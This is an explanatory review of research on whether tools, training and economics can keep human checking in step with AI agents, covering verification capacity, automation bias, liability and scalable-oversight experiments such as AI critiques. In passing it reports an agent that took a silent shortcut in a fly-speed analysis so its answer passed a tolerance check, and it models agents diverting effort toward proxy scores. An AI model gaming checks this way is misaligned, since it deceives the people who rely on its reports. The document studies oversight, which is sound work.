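# Can tools and training keep human oversight in step with AI agents?

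## What does it mean for human oversight to keep up with AI agents?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

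An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Oversight takes human time, and agents can produce work faster than anyone can read it. One response is to limit what agents may do. Another is to strengthen the checkers, the people who judge whether an agent's output or action is right, safe and as intended. Proposed aids include AI critics that point out flaws, better interfaces, evidence that a machine can verify, rules for choosing which cases a person sees, training, and practice on simulated cases.

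### What a checker has to do

A user gives an agent a goal in plain language. A language model interprets the goal and makes a plan, and other software carries out the plan by running code, opening files or calling on other services. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". Errors can enter at any stage. The model may misread the goal, the plan may omit a constraint, or a tool may fail. The user delegates decisions as well as labour, because the agent chooses how to do the task.

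Checking such work means noticing that something needs scrutiny, finding the error, and correcting it in time. A checker can fail at any of these steps. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers at first failed to notice that a result needed scrutiny. They had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the researchers took the run for a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they went back over how the agent had reached its figures. Errors like this are silent defects, which trigger no visible failure and leave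 the work looking finished and correct.

To find a silent defect, a checker often has to read the agent's trace, the record of its steps, reasons and results. Traces are long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to name the two US cities where presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a checker about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

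Correcting an agent in time is even harder once it has deleted a file or sent a payment. Bengio and colleagues warn that agent failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene. Passi and Singh argue that useful intervention also depends on knowing what the agent can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it. In their view, companies that build agents tend to provide controls such as pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the first two conditions, and a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Their fieldwork comes from a laboratory that tests agents professionally, so it shows how checking goes wrong but not how often.

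### Verification capacity

Verification capacity is how much AI work people can check in a given time at a given accuracy.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 items a day and 50 of them are wrong. A checker has time to read 200 items, picked at random, and about 10 of those will be wrong. The checker's *hit rate*, the share of errors they catch in the items they read, is 70%. So they catch about 7 of the day's 50 errors, and about 43 get through.

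Suppose a tool doubles the checker's reading speed but makes the reading shallower, so that the hit rate drops to 50%. The checker now reads 400 items a day, which contain 20 errors, and catches 10. The checker is less reliable on each item but catches more errors per day. The tool would stop being worth having only if the hit rate fell to 35%, when the checker would read twice as much to catch the same 7 errors.

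Then the agents double their output to 2,000 items, with errors just as common as before. The checker still reads 400 and still catches 10, but there are now 100 errors to catch. The caught share halves, from 20% to 10%. In general, for a random sample,

share of errors caught = (items read ÷ items produced) × hit rate.

This formula does not include the agents' error rate, so more accurate agents reduce the number of missed errors without changing the share caught. If the agents' error rate had halved while their output doubled, the checker would have missed 45 errors, compared with 40 before the doubling and 90 if the error rate had stayed the same. "Keeping up" can therefore mean holding steady either the share of errors caught or the number missed, and a checker may manage one without the other. Whether more of the checker's hours are worth the money is a separate economic question.

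The example has so far ignored the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound items that a checker wrongly rejects. Working alone, the invented checker reads 190 sound items a day and, at a false alarm rate of 10%, rejects 19 of them. With the tool, the checker reads 380 and rejects 38. If each false alarm takes a quarter of an hour to sort out, the tool helps catch three extra errors but adds nearly five hours of work on false alarms.

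As agents get better, a larger share of rejections are false alarms. With the tool, and with 5% of items wrong, about one rejection in five is justified. If only 1% of items were wrong, the same checker and tool would catch 2 errors a day and reject about 40 sound items, so about one rejection in twenty would be justified. People have good reason to start ignoring objections that are mostly mistaken.

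A hit rate means little, then, until one knows the false alarm rate that goes with it. Someone who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. For this reason Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, score checking tasks with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that uses both rates together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same theory for oversight in general. It separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell errors from sound work, from *response bias*, how ready the person is to report an error on a given amount of evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

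d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The invented checker, with 70% hits and 10% false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.8. With the tool, hits fall to 50% while false alarms stay at 10%, so d′ falls to about 1.3 and the checker is worse at telling good work from bad. If the tool had also cut false alarms to 3%, d′ would have been about 1.9. The checker would then be at least as discerning as before, but less inclined to object. Simply warning a checker to be careful can have the opposite effect, raising both hits and false alarms without improving discernment. An experiment that reports only hits can't distinguish these cases.

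### Two yardsticks for any aid

We can evaluate an aid for human checkers by comparing the assisted person's accuracy with the same person's accuracy without help, or with the accuracy of an AI judge whose verdicts nobody reviews. Assisted people often judge more accurately than they would without help, but not more accurately than the AI judge.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when a person and an AI together outperform the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity". Gaube and colleagues treat synergy as the most demanding of three standards for oversight; the other two are taking over when the AI fails and detecting its errors.

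Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.23. An update confined to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis, and found a similar gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage, but its agreement with the earlier analysis, which was done by hand, makes it more credible. In both analyses, results varied widely between experiments. Most of the tasks also did not involve checking an agent's work, so the averages are more useful as a warning about what to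 expect by default than as a forecast for any particular aid.

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in the 2024 analysis shows how the yardsticks can come apart. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

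On the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised participants' scores by 14 percentage points, but they would have scored higher by accepting every one of its answers. On the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. Their pooled results fit this explanation. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

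As AI judges improve, an aid built on them may raise people's accuracy further above its unassisted level while leaving it further below the AI's. People who are less accurate than the AI even with the aid are not there to add accuracy, but law, ethics or safety may still require a human decision. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible goal in such settings.

### Reliance and automation bias

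The two tasks in the table differ in how people used the AI's advice. *Over-reliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. The hotel figures imply a good deal of under-reliance. The team scored 4 points below the AI alone, so it must have rejected correct answers more often than it fixed wrong ones. The reverse is true for the bird task, where the AI was wrong on 27 of every 100 images and participants must have corrected at least 17 of those to reach 90%.

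*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance, which can also come from haste or ignorance of the subject. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

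Both appear in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which describes an experiment with computer alerts for people prescribing drugs. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alert software. This last result is troubling for anyone designing tools for checkers, because it suggests that people took the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong. Experiments on what checkers see could show how to present advice so that this happens less.

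### Bainbridge's ironies

Worries of this kind are older than modern AI. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on factories, power plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, who mostly end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, two tasks they are badly placed to do.

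Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot confirm in real time that a computer is deciding correctly if engineers installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

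Taking over is hard because people become clumsy at manual control without practice, and they recall knowledge readily only if they use it often. An operator who has spent months watching may be a novice again when the alarm sounds, at a moment that probably calls for more than ordinary skill. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience.

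Several of Bainbridge's remedies resemble the aids now offered to people who check AI: alarms, displays of what the process should be doing, computers that make decisions by methods and at a pace people can follow, regular periods of manual work, and simulators. Bainbridge also noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training, because operators no longer get practice from their ordinary work.

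Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that an agent's user is both its customer and its overseer, and has to follow a stream of plans, tool calls and results that arrives faster than anyone can properly review. After repeated requests for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. The position paper assembles other people's findings and reports no new experiment.

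The parallel with the plant operators Bainbridge described in 1983 is also imperfect. They watched dials that barely moved, whereas a person checking agents has far too much to read. Much agent work can also wait for review, unlike a runaway reactor. But agents' errors may be nearly as rare as plant failures. If agents make an error in one item out of a hundred, a checker who reads 400 items in an eight-hour day will come across about four errors, or one every two hours.

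## Why might checking become the scarce resource, and who would pay for more of it?

Whether more checking is worth paying for depends on what a check costs and who bears the loss when nobody makes one. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu address both questions in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper from February 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work largely on its own across many kinds of task. They argue that once agents can do work almost for free, growth will depend on how much of that work people can check and answer for.

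### Two costs for every task

Catalini, Hui and Wu picture the economy as a long list of tasks, each with a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In the simplest version of their model,

cost to automate = i ÷ K,

where i is the difficulty of automating the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the computing power available to agents, adjusted for the knowledge they can draw on. Firms hand a task to agents when this cost falls below the wage of a person who could do it. Doubling K halves the cost for every task on the list, so with enough computing power agents undercut people at all of them.

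In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a Californian state senator's town hall, Wu (2026) argues that a task is hard to automate when it is hard to measure whether it has gone well. The older view was that education and prestige protect a job. On Wu's account, if software can score the results of a task, agents can learn to do it, however many years of study it used to require.

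The cost to verify has more parts:

cost to verify = (w × t) ÷ (S × χ).

- w is the checker's wage.
- t is the feedback delay, the time before the true outcome of the work shows itself. It runs from milliseconds, for an error that stops a program from compiling, to years, for an investment in a start-up.
- S is the checker's expertise, built up through experience. An expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it.
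- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the help that checkers get from a stock of past verification records, such as logged failures, near misses and settled disputes. With no such records, χ can be set at 1.

Suppose a firm is willing to spend up to $250 on checking one of an agent's reports. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this limit the verification budget, B. With invented numbers for everything else, the formula gives:

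| Situation | w (per hour) | t (hours) | S | χ | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $80 | 10 | 2 | 1 | $400 |
| A tool shortens the delay | $80 | 6 | 2 | 1 | $240 |
| Training doubles expertise | $80 | 10 | 4 | 1 | $200 |
| Training doubles expertise, and wages rise to match the market | $200 | 10 | 4 | 1 | $500 |
| Past records double the speed of checks | $80 | 10 | 2 | 2 | $200 |

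At the starting point the check costs more than the firm will pay, so the report goes out unchecked. A tool lowers t. Catalini, Hui and Wu also allow tools to raise S, because software that condenses an agent's behaviour into a few readable signals makes an hour of expert attention more productive. Training raises S, but it may also raise w. If wages rise faster than expertise, checks become more expensive, a problem that Catalini, Hui and Wu call "verification cost disease". An experiment showing that training improves people's accuracy therefore doesn't establish that it makes checking cheaper. Training many people at once might raise S without raising w as much, since a larger supply of experts should hold their wages down.

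The feedback delay is the oddest term in the formula. At $80 an hour and an S of 4, a decision whose outcome takes two years to emerge would cost about $350,000 to verify, even if the expert spent only an afternoon on it. Catalini, Hui and Wu defend this by saying that the firm pays the expert both to inspect the work and to remain answerable for it until the outcome is known. But one expert can have a hundred such judgments pending at once, and the price of answering for a decision should depend on how much money it could lose, which the formula omits. The formula is therefore safer to use as a list of what makes checking expensive than to calculate the cost.

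### The share of work that people can afford to check

Suppose agents can do 80 out of 100 tasks more cheaply than people can. People can afford to check the results of 60 tasks, 50 of which are among the agents' 80. Catalini, Hui and Wu define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably, which here is 80% − 60% = 20%. They acknowledge that the gap understates how much of the agents' work goes unchecked. Here that is 30 tasks, because 10 of the 60 that people can check are tasks agents don't do. The verifiable share of the agents' work, s, is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

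Some unchecked work is perfectly good. To estimate the harm, Catalini, Hui and Wu multiply the unchecked work by the degree to which agents have departed from what people wanted:

harmful unchecked work = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the total amount of agents' work and τ (tau) is their alignment, from 0 for agents that serve none of their users' intent to 1 for agents that serve all of it. If agents do 800 units of work and τ is 0.9, then 300 units go unchecked and 30 are harmful. Doubling the agents doubles the harm to 60, unless s or τ rises. The same equation can set a ceiling on deployment. A society prepared to tolerate only 30 harmful units would have to hold agents to 800 units of work until checking or alignment improved.

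Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the verifiable share to shrink if nobody intervenes. Expertise comes from practice and fades without it, so in their model it settles at

S = (ordinary practice + simulated practice) ÷ rate of forgetting.

If ordinary work supplies 8 units of practice a year and people lose 20% of their expertise a year, their stock of expertise, S, settles at 40. If agents then do half of that work, which may well be the half that juniors used to learn on, S drops to 20 and every check costs twice as much. Four units of simulated practice a year would bring S back to 40.

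Catalini, Hui and Wu also describe a "codifier's curse". Experts who correct an agent's work leave a record of their corrections, and developers can use that record to train the next agent. The records that make checking cheaper can thus make automation cheaper too, so some of the money spent on checking to close the gap will help agents pull further ahead. They distinguish finished work, such as completed code and signed contracts, from records of rejections and near misses. Agents mainly learn what to do from the first, while people and software mainly learn what to refuse from the second. In practice, a log of rejected code can surely be used for some of each.

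### Why a firm might skip a check that society would want

Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article published by MIT's business school, describes companies that ship more AI-written code than anyone could realistically audit. These companies may be acting out of calculation rather than carelessness, having weighed the cost of checking the code against the share of any damage that they would have to pay for.

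In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who hands a task to an AI system pays for the system, any checking, and redoing the work when a check finds an error. Suppose an agent gets a job right 95% of the time. A check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, and redoing a faulty job costs $100. The check finds errors in 4% of jobs, so checking costs the firm an average of $24 per job, including repairs. If each uncaught error does $2,000 of damage, the check prevents an average of $80 of damage per job, leaving society $56 better off.

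If the firm would have to pay for only a quarter of the damage, however, checking saves it just $20 and costs $24, so it ships the work unchecked. Customers and strangers bear the rest. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this one the "Trojan Horse" externality because the unchecked work looks like ordinary output until its defects appear.

Either a law or a tool could persuade the firm to start checking. A law that made it pay for half the damage would raise its saving to $40. A tool that cut the price of a check to $10, without making it less accurate, would lower the total cost to $14, and the firm would start checking without any change in the law. Better tools can therefore increase the number of checks as well as the accuracy of each one.

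*Delegation and Verification Under AI* also shows that small changes in ability can make people abruptly stop checking the work they delegate. When 3% of jobs are wrong, the firm that pays for half the damage checks them, and 6 errors in every 1,000 jobs get through. When only 2.5% are wrong, a check costs the firm more than it saves. The firm stops checking, and 25 errors in every 1,000 jobs get through, about four times as many as before, even though the agents have improved. Deploying unchecked work is a market failure only when a check would have prevented more damage than it cost. If only 1% of jobs were wrong, a $20 check would cost more than all the damage it prevented, and even a government that counted everyone's losses would skip it.

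Catalini, Hui and Wu add that checking helps firms other than the one that pays for it. One company's checks produce tools, precedents and knowledge about failures that its rivals can use, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to check first. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem in research. An author only has to set out an argument clearly once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to spend time doing so. If an extra hour of the author's time saved six minutes for each of 200 readers, the readers would save 20 hours in total and the author would gain nothing.

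*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which owners may do too much checking rather than too little. They buy AI capacity, and they buy verification to keep agents from diverting that capacity towards a score meant only as a guide. Each owner decides how much to verify assuming that wages will stay fixed. But when all owners verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each earns less from verification than expected. Leaving aside risks that all firms share, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. Shared risks count against such a cut, because verification makes losses less likely.

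Even there, society gains when firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification, because output barely changes and agents divert less of the remaining capacity. This is a reason to focus on the ratio of checking to agents rather than total spending on checking. A subsidy for checkers that let firms add agents at the same pace might do less good than a rule tying the number of agents a firm runs to the amount of work it can check.

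### Making deployers pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu want firms to pay for the damage their agents cause. Commercial agents above some level of autonomy would need liability insurance or a capital reserve proportional to the scale of their work and the harm they could do. Firms facing that cost would choose to spend more on verification. Insurers can't set a price without data, so governments would first have to require standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. Catalini, Hui and Wu concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest effects of very capable systems.

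A small market for insured AI agents already exists. Catalini, Hui and Wu report that the voice-technology company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026. A specialist underwriter had certified it after simulated attacks, which gave insurers a measure of the risk. Customers pay for this checking through the product's price. Murray reports that Catalini expects firms to profit from "liability as a service", selling a guarantee along with the software.

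Deciding who should be liable is harder, because many people may have a part in an agent's mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which places liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could each reduce it, all of them need some liability, or those without it will invest too little in prevention. Present rules do badly by this test, because the employee who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. Increasing the approver's liability would make them more anxious about approving but would not improve the component.

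Lawyers also disagree about whether victims should have to prove fault. Under strict liability they don't have to, and some legal scholars favour it for AI because fault is so hard to trace. *Acting with AI* (2026) instead favours examining how the person and the system shared the decision, and whether the person had a real chance to exercise judgment. A court needs evidence to do this, but the developer or deployer often controls the logs. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is truly unavailable, but argues against treating missing logs as neutral when the company decided what to record. If a court held missing logs against the company, the company would have a reason to keep good ones, which would also make checking cheaper.

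A government can also require firms to provide human checkers. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act obliges firms that deploy a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so those firms pay for it. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. Neither is assured with agents, so a company could hire trained overseers, as the law requires, who are still unable to oversee the system.

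### Public money for practice and augmentation

Liability gives a firm a reason to check its own work today, but much less reason to train checkers who may leave for a rival or to publish records that every competitor could learn from. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want governments to pay for part of the supply of checking. They propose public registries of outcomes and failures, grants for independent researchers who probe widely used systems, and money for training and for tools that extend what a person can check, which they call human augmentation.

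The case for training rests on precedent, since governments already subsidise it in aviation, medicine and defence, where mistakes have serious consequences and real emergencies are too rare to learn from. Catalini, Hui and Wu would extend the subsidies to cybersecurity, emergency response, infrastructure and the management of financial crises, with "flight simulators for work" that keep a reserve of experts in practice. They worry that a generation without independent judgment would have to leave the checking to AI systems, which may share the blind spots of the agents they check.

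One argument for augmentation is about equality. If people need these tools to take part in the economy, the labour market could split, perhaps permanently, between a small elite who direct many agents and a large class of workers without the tools. By this argument, governments should treat augmentation as they treat literacy or internet access.

That fear is plausible, but it does not follow from the model, which has a single stock of expertise and doesn't distinguish between rich and poor workers. Some of the evidence that Catalini, Hui and Wu review suggests the opposite. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a company as it introduced an AI tool, and Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an experiment. Both studies found that AI assistance helped less skilled workers the most and narrowed the differences between workers. Those workers were using AI to produce work, though, and checking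 an agent's output may reward existing expertise more. Catalini describes the divide differently in *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Farsight, the magazine of a Danish futures institute. He sees a possible split into "two cultures", between people with the drive to build things with AI and people content to consume what it makes. Free tools would do little for people who don't want to use them, though they would help those who can't afford them.

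The proposal is also vague about what governments should buy. Catalini, Hui and Wu use "augmentation" to cover everything from software that summarises an agent's behaviour to brain-computer interfaces. They don't estimate what any of it would cost or how much more checking a given sum would buy.

Catalini's priorities in the Farsight interview differ in emphasis from the paper's. He puts education and retraining first, followed by support for open-source models, public data on outcomes, and good conditions for new companies. He doesn't list mandatory insurance, although he wants the public data partly so that insurance markets can work. He argues that detailed rules written in advance will be obsolete by the time they take effect, and that governments should make verification easier to build and sell. That may not be enough if the paper is right about why firms underinvest in checking, because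 a firm that pays for little of the damage it causes has little reason to buy better tools.

### Must checking stay expensive?

In the formulas above, computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the cost to verify, and the widening gap between the two follows from that modelling choice. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". The paper itself does not treat that time as fixed, since tools, training and records can all reduce the cost to verify. Catalini, Hui and Wu also list fields where checking an answer is already much easier than understanding how it was found, such as protein folding and mathematical proof.

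They do make the cost of checking depend on computing power when an AI system does the checking, and that cost then falls towards zero. The problem remains because they assume that errors shared by the agent and its AI checker will make the agents' work drift much faster from what people want. They don't estimate how much faster, nor how quickly expertise fades, what share of damage firms pay for, or how quickly alignment erodes as the gap widens. The curves in their diagrams use illustrative values. Much of their account of market failure is a sketch, and they leave the full formal treatment for a later version.

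Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 447* that the paper was full of enjoyable ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop". The economic theory seemed to Clark to be more for show than to support the argument, and parts of the text felt AI-generated, though Clark admitted there was no way to know. The complaint about the theory is partly fair. The equations are useful because they make the assumptions easy to find, but several of the propositions restate those assumptions. For example, it is true by definition that a larger verification budget makes more tasks affordable to verify.

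*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models scientific publishing and finds that how much gets checked depends on whether AI makes checking easier as well as writing. In the model, readers have limited attention and use an author's reputation to decide what to check. They ignore authors with poor reputations, trust those with very good ones, and verify the papers in between. If AI makes papers easier to write but no easier to check, this middle band narrows until readers verify almost nothing. If AI reduces the attention needed for checking twice as fast as it reduces the effort of writing, the band widens, and readers verify every paper by the time writing takes half the original effort and checking a quarter of the original attention. If both fell at the same rate, readers would go on checking the same range of authors, because the outcome depends on the ratio between the two.

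Whether checking costs can fall that fast probably varies by field. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a study of how firms assemble products from AI components, observes that agents often make work cheaper to assemble without making it equally cheaper to defend. Some of that difficulty exists only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, and it should shrink when somebody does. The paper gives less reason to expect a quick fall where checking needs professional judgment or knowledge of the setting. Catalini, Hui and Wu set their work against that of the economist Pascual Restrepo, who models a more distant future in which AI eventually automates every task essential to growth. If checking is one of those tasks, human checkers are a temporary bottleneck, and a long programme of public training looks like a poorer investment.

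Some evidence suggests that checking can cancel out the gains from AI. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers, working on their own projects, were about 19% slower with AI tools. They spent much of their time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and it measured the total time for a job rather than the time spent checking.

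*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a more direct measure for software, the "Verification Tax", which is the cost of automated tests, human review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. Tracking it over time would show whether checking was taking up a larger share of the total cost. But the ratio doubles when the cost of generation halves, even if reviewers work exactly as before, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that checking has become harder. A low figure can also mean that reviewers are approving code without checking it carefully. The paper therefore recommends lowering the cost of verification for a fixed standard of reliability.

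Experiments on checkers can apply that standard to several of the model's premises. They can test whether a tool shortens a check without lowering the hit rate, whether training raises expertise and for how long, and whether people who delegate their work lose the skill to judge it. The formula for the cost to verify treats work as either checked or unchecked, so a tool that halved the time but missed twice as many errors would appear only as an improvement. The economic premises need other evidence, because no laboratory study of reviewers can establish what share of the damage firms pay for, how expert wages will respond to demand, or how much one firm's checking benefits its rivals. Those quantities determine how much of the checking the public should pay for.

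## Do AI critics and AI debates help people judge AI answers?

Research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors is called *scalable oversight*. One approach is to have an AI critic look for errors and let a person decide whether they are real. Confirming a bug is usually easier than finding it, so someone who would have missed a fault in a long program may recognise it when a critic points to the line. But the critic is often the same model that produced the work, or a closely related one, so it may be just as unreliable.

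### Testing help on questions that experts can answer

To measure whether such help works, researchers need questions that are too hard for the participants but have known answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design called "sandwiching", in which the model is more capable at a task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts work with the model, without the experts' help, until they are convinced that they can get reliable answers from it. The experts then mark the results to find out whether that confidence was justified. The non-experts are in the position that everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human expert, except that in the test the experts can count their mistakes.

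Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a small, simplified version at the AI company Anthropic (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022), using multiple-choice questions with published answers in place of live experts. Most later experiments have also used such questions, which makes scoring easy but leaves out work with no single right answer.

### Open conversation

Bowman and colleagues let people chat with the model however they liked. One task used MMLU, which has exam questions from secondary-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which has reading questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per reading question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the whole text. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

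| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher on both tasks than they did alone and higher than the model did alone, a result called complementarity. According to their notes, on the exam questions they asked the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, or started a new conversation for each option and asked whether that option was true. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

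The experiment had only five people per task, and Bowman and colleagues dropped the best performer from each group because that person, working alone, had beaten the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which techniques worked. That feedback isn't available when nobody knows the answers. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

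Recchia, Mangat and colleagues later reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and proposed another explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. In an invented example with four options per question, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 57%. If they copy the model instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of the questions they don't know, they score about 75%. Participants scored almost exactly that, so they could have achieved their results without any skill at spotting the model's errors.

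Under this strategy,

gain over the model alone = share of answers the person knows × share the model gets wrong.

Here the gain is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 percentage points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same person would add only about 2 points. Gains that come from people's own knowledge will shrink as models learn more.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Recchia and colleagues found that conversations about the exam questions averaged 5.6 turns when participants ended up wrong and 4.5 when they ended up right. Longer conversations also went with wrong answers in a second dataset. But hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers, even if the conversations helped. The reading task showed no such pattern, and people may have benefited there from looking up the model's quotations in the text.

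### Written critiques

A critique gives the checker a specific claim to test, such as a missing fact or a faulty line of code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries written by the model, by people trying to write good ones, and by people who had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Assisted participants also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by how helpful the model estimated each would be, and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

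People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. They took slightly longer with the critiques, mostly because they had more to write down.

False alarms rose as well, because assisted participants made more criticisms and about the same share were invalid. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. On summaries written by the model, the share that drew any criticism rose from 54% to 78%. Nobody had independently established which of those summaries were sound, so some of that rise may have come from a greater readiness to object rather than better judgment.

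Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and no clear evidence that this gap was smaller in larger models. A critic's failure to find a problem is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound. The experiment with prescribing alerts suggests that people may give it too much weight.

Two years later OpenAI tried critiques on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code that ChatGPT had written. Training went as follows:

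1. Contractors edited the code to insert subtle bugs and wrote a description of each one.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them, with the known bug as a reference.
3. A second model learned to predict those ratings.
4. Further training pushed the critic towards critiques that the second model would rate highly.

Without the inserted bugs, contractors rating a critique might have overlooked a serious bug that the critique also missed, or rewarded a confident but false remark.

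CriticGPT then produced several candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + (length weight × number of passages criticised).

A larger weight favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more trivial complaints and report more bugs that don't exist. Before any person sees the critique, a developer can set the weight to either catch more real bugs or raise fewer false alarms.

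The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' lower scores mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

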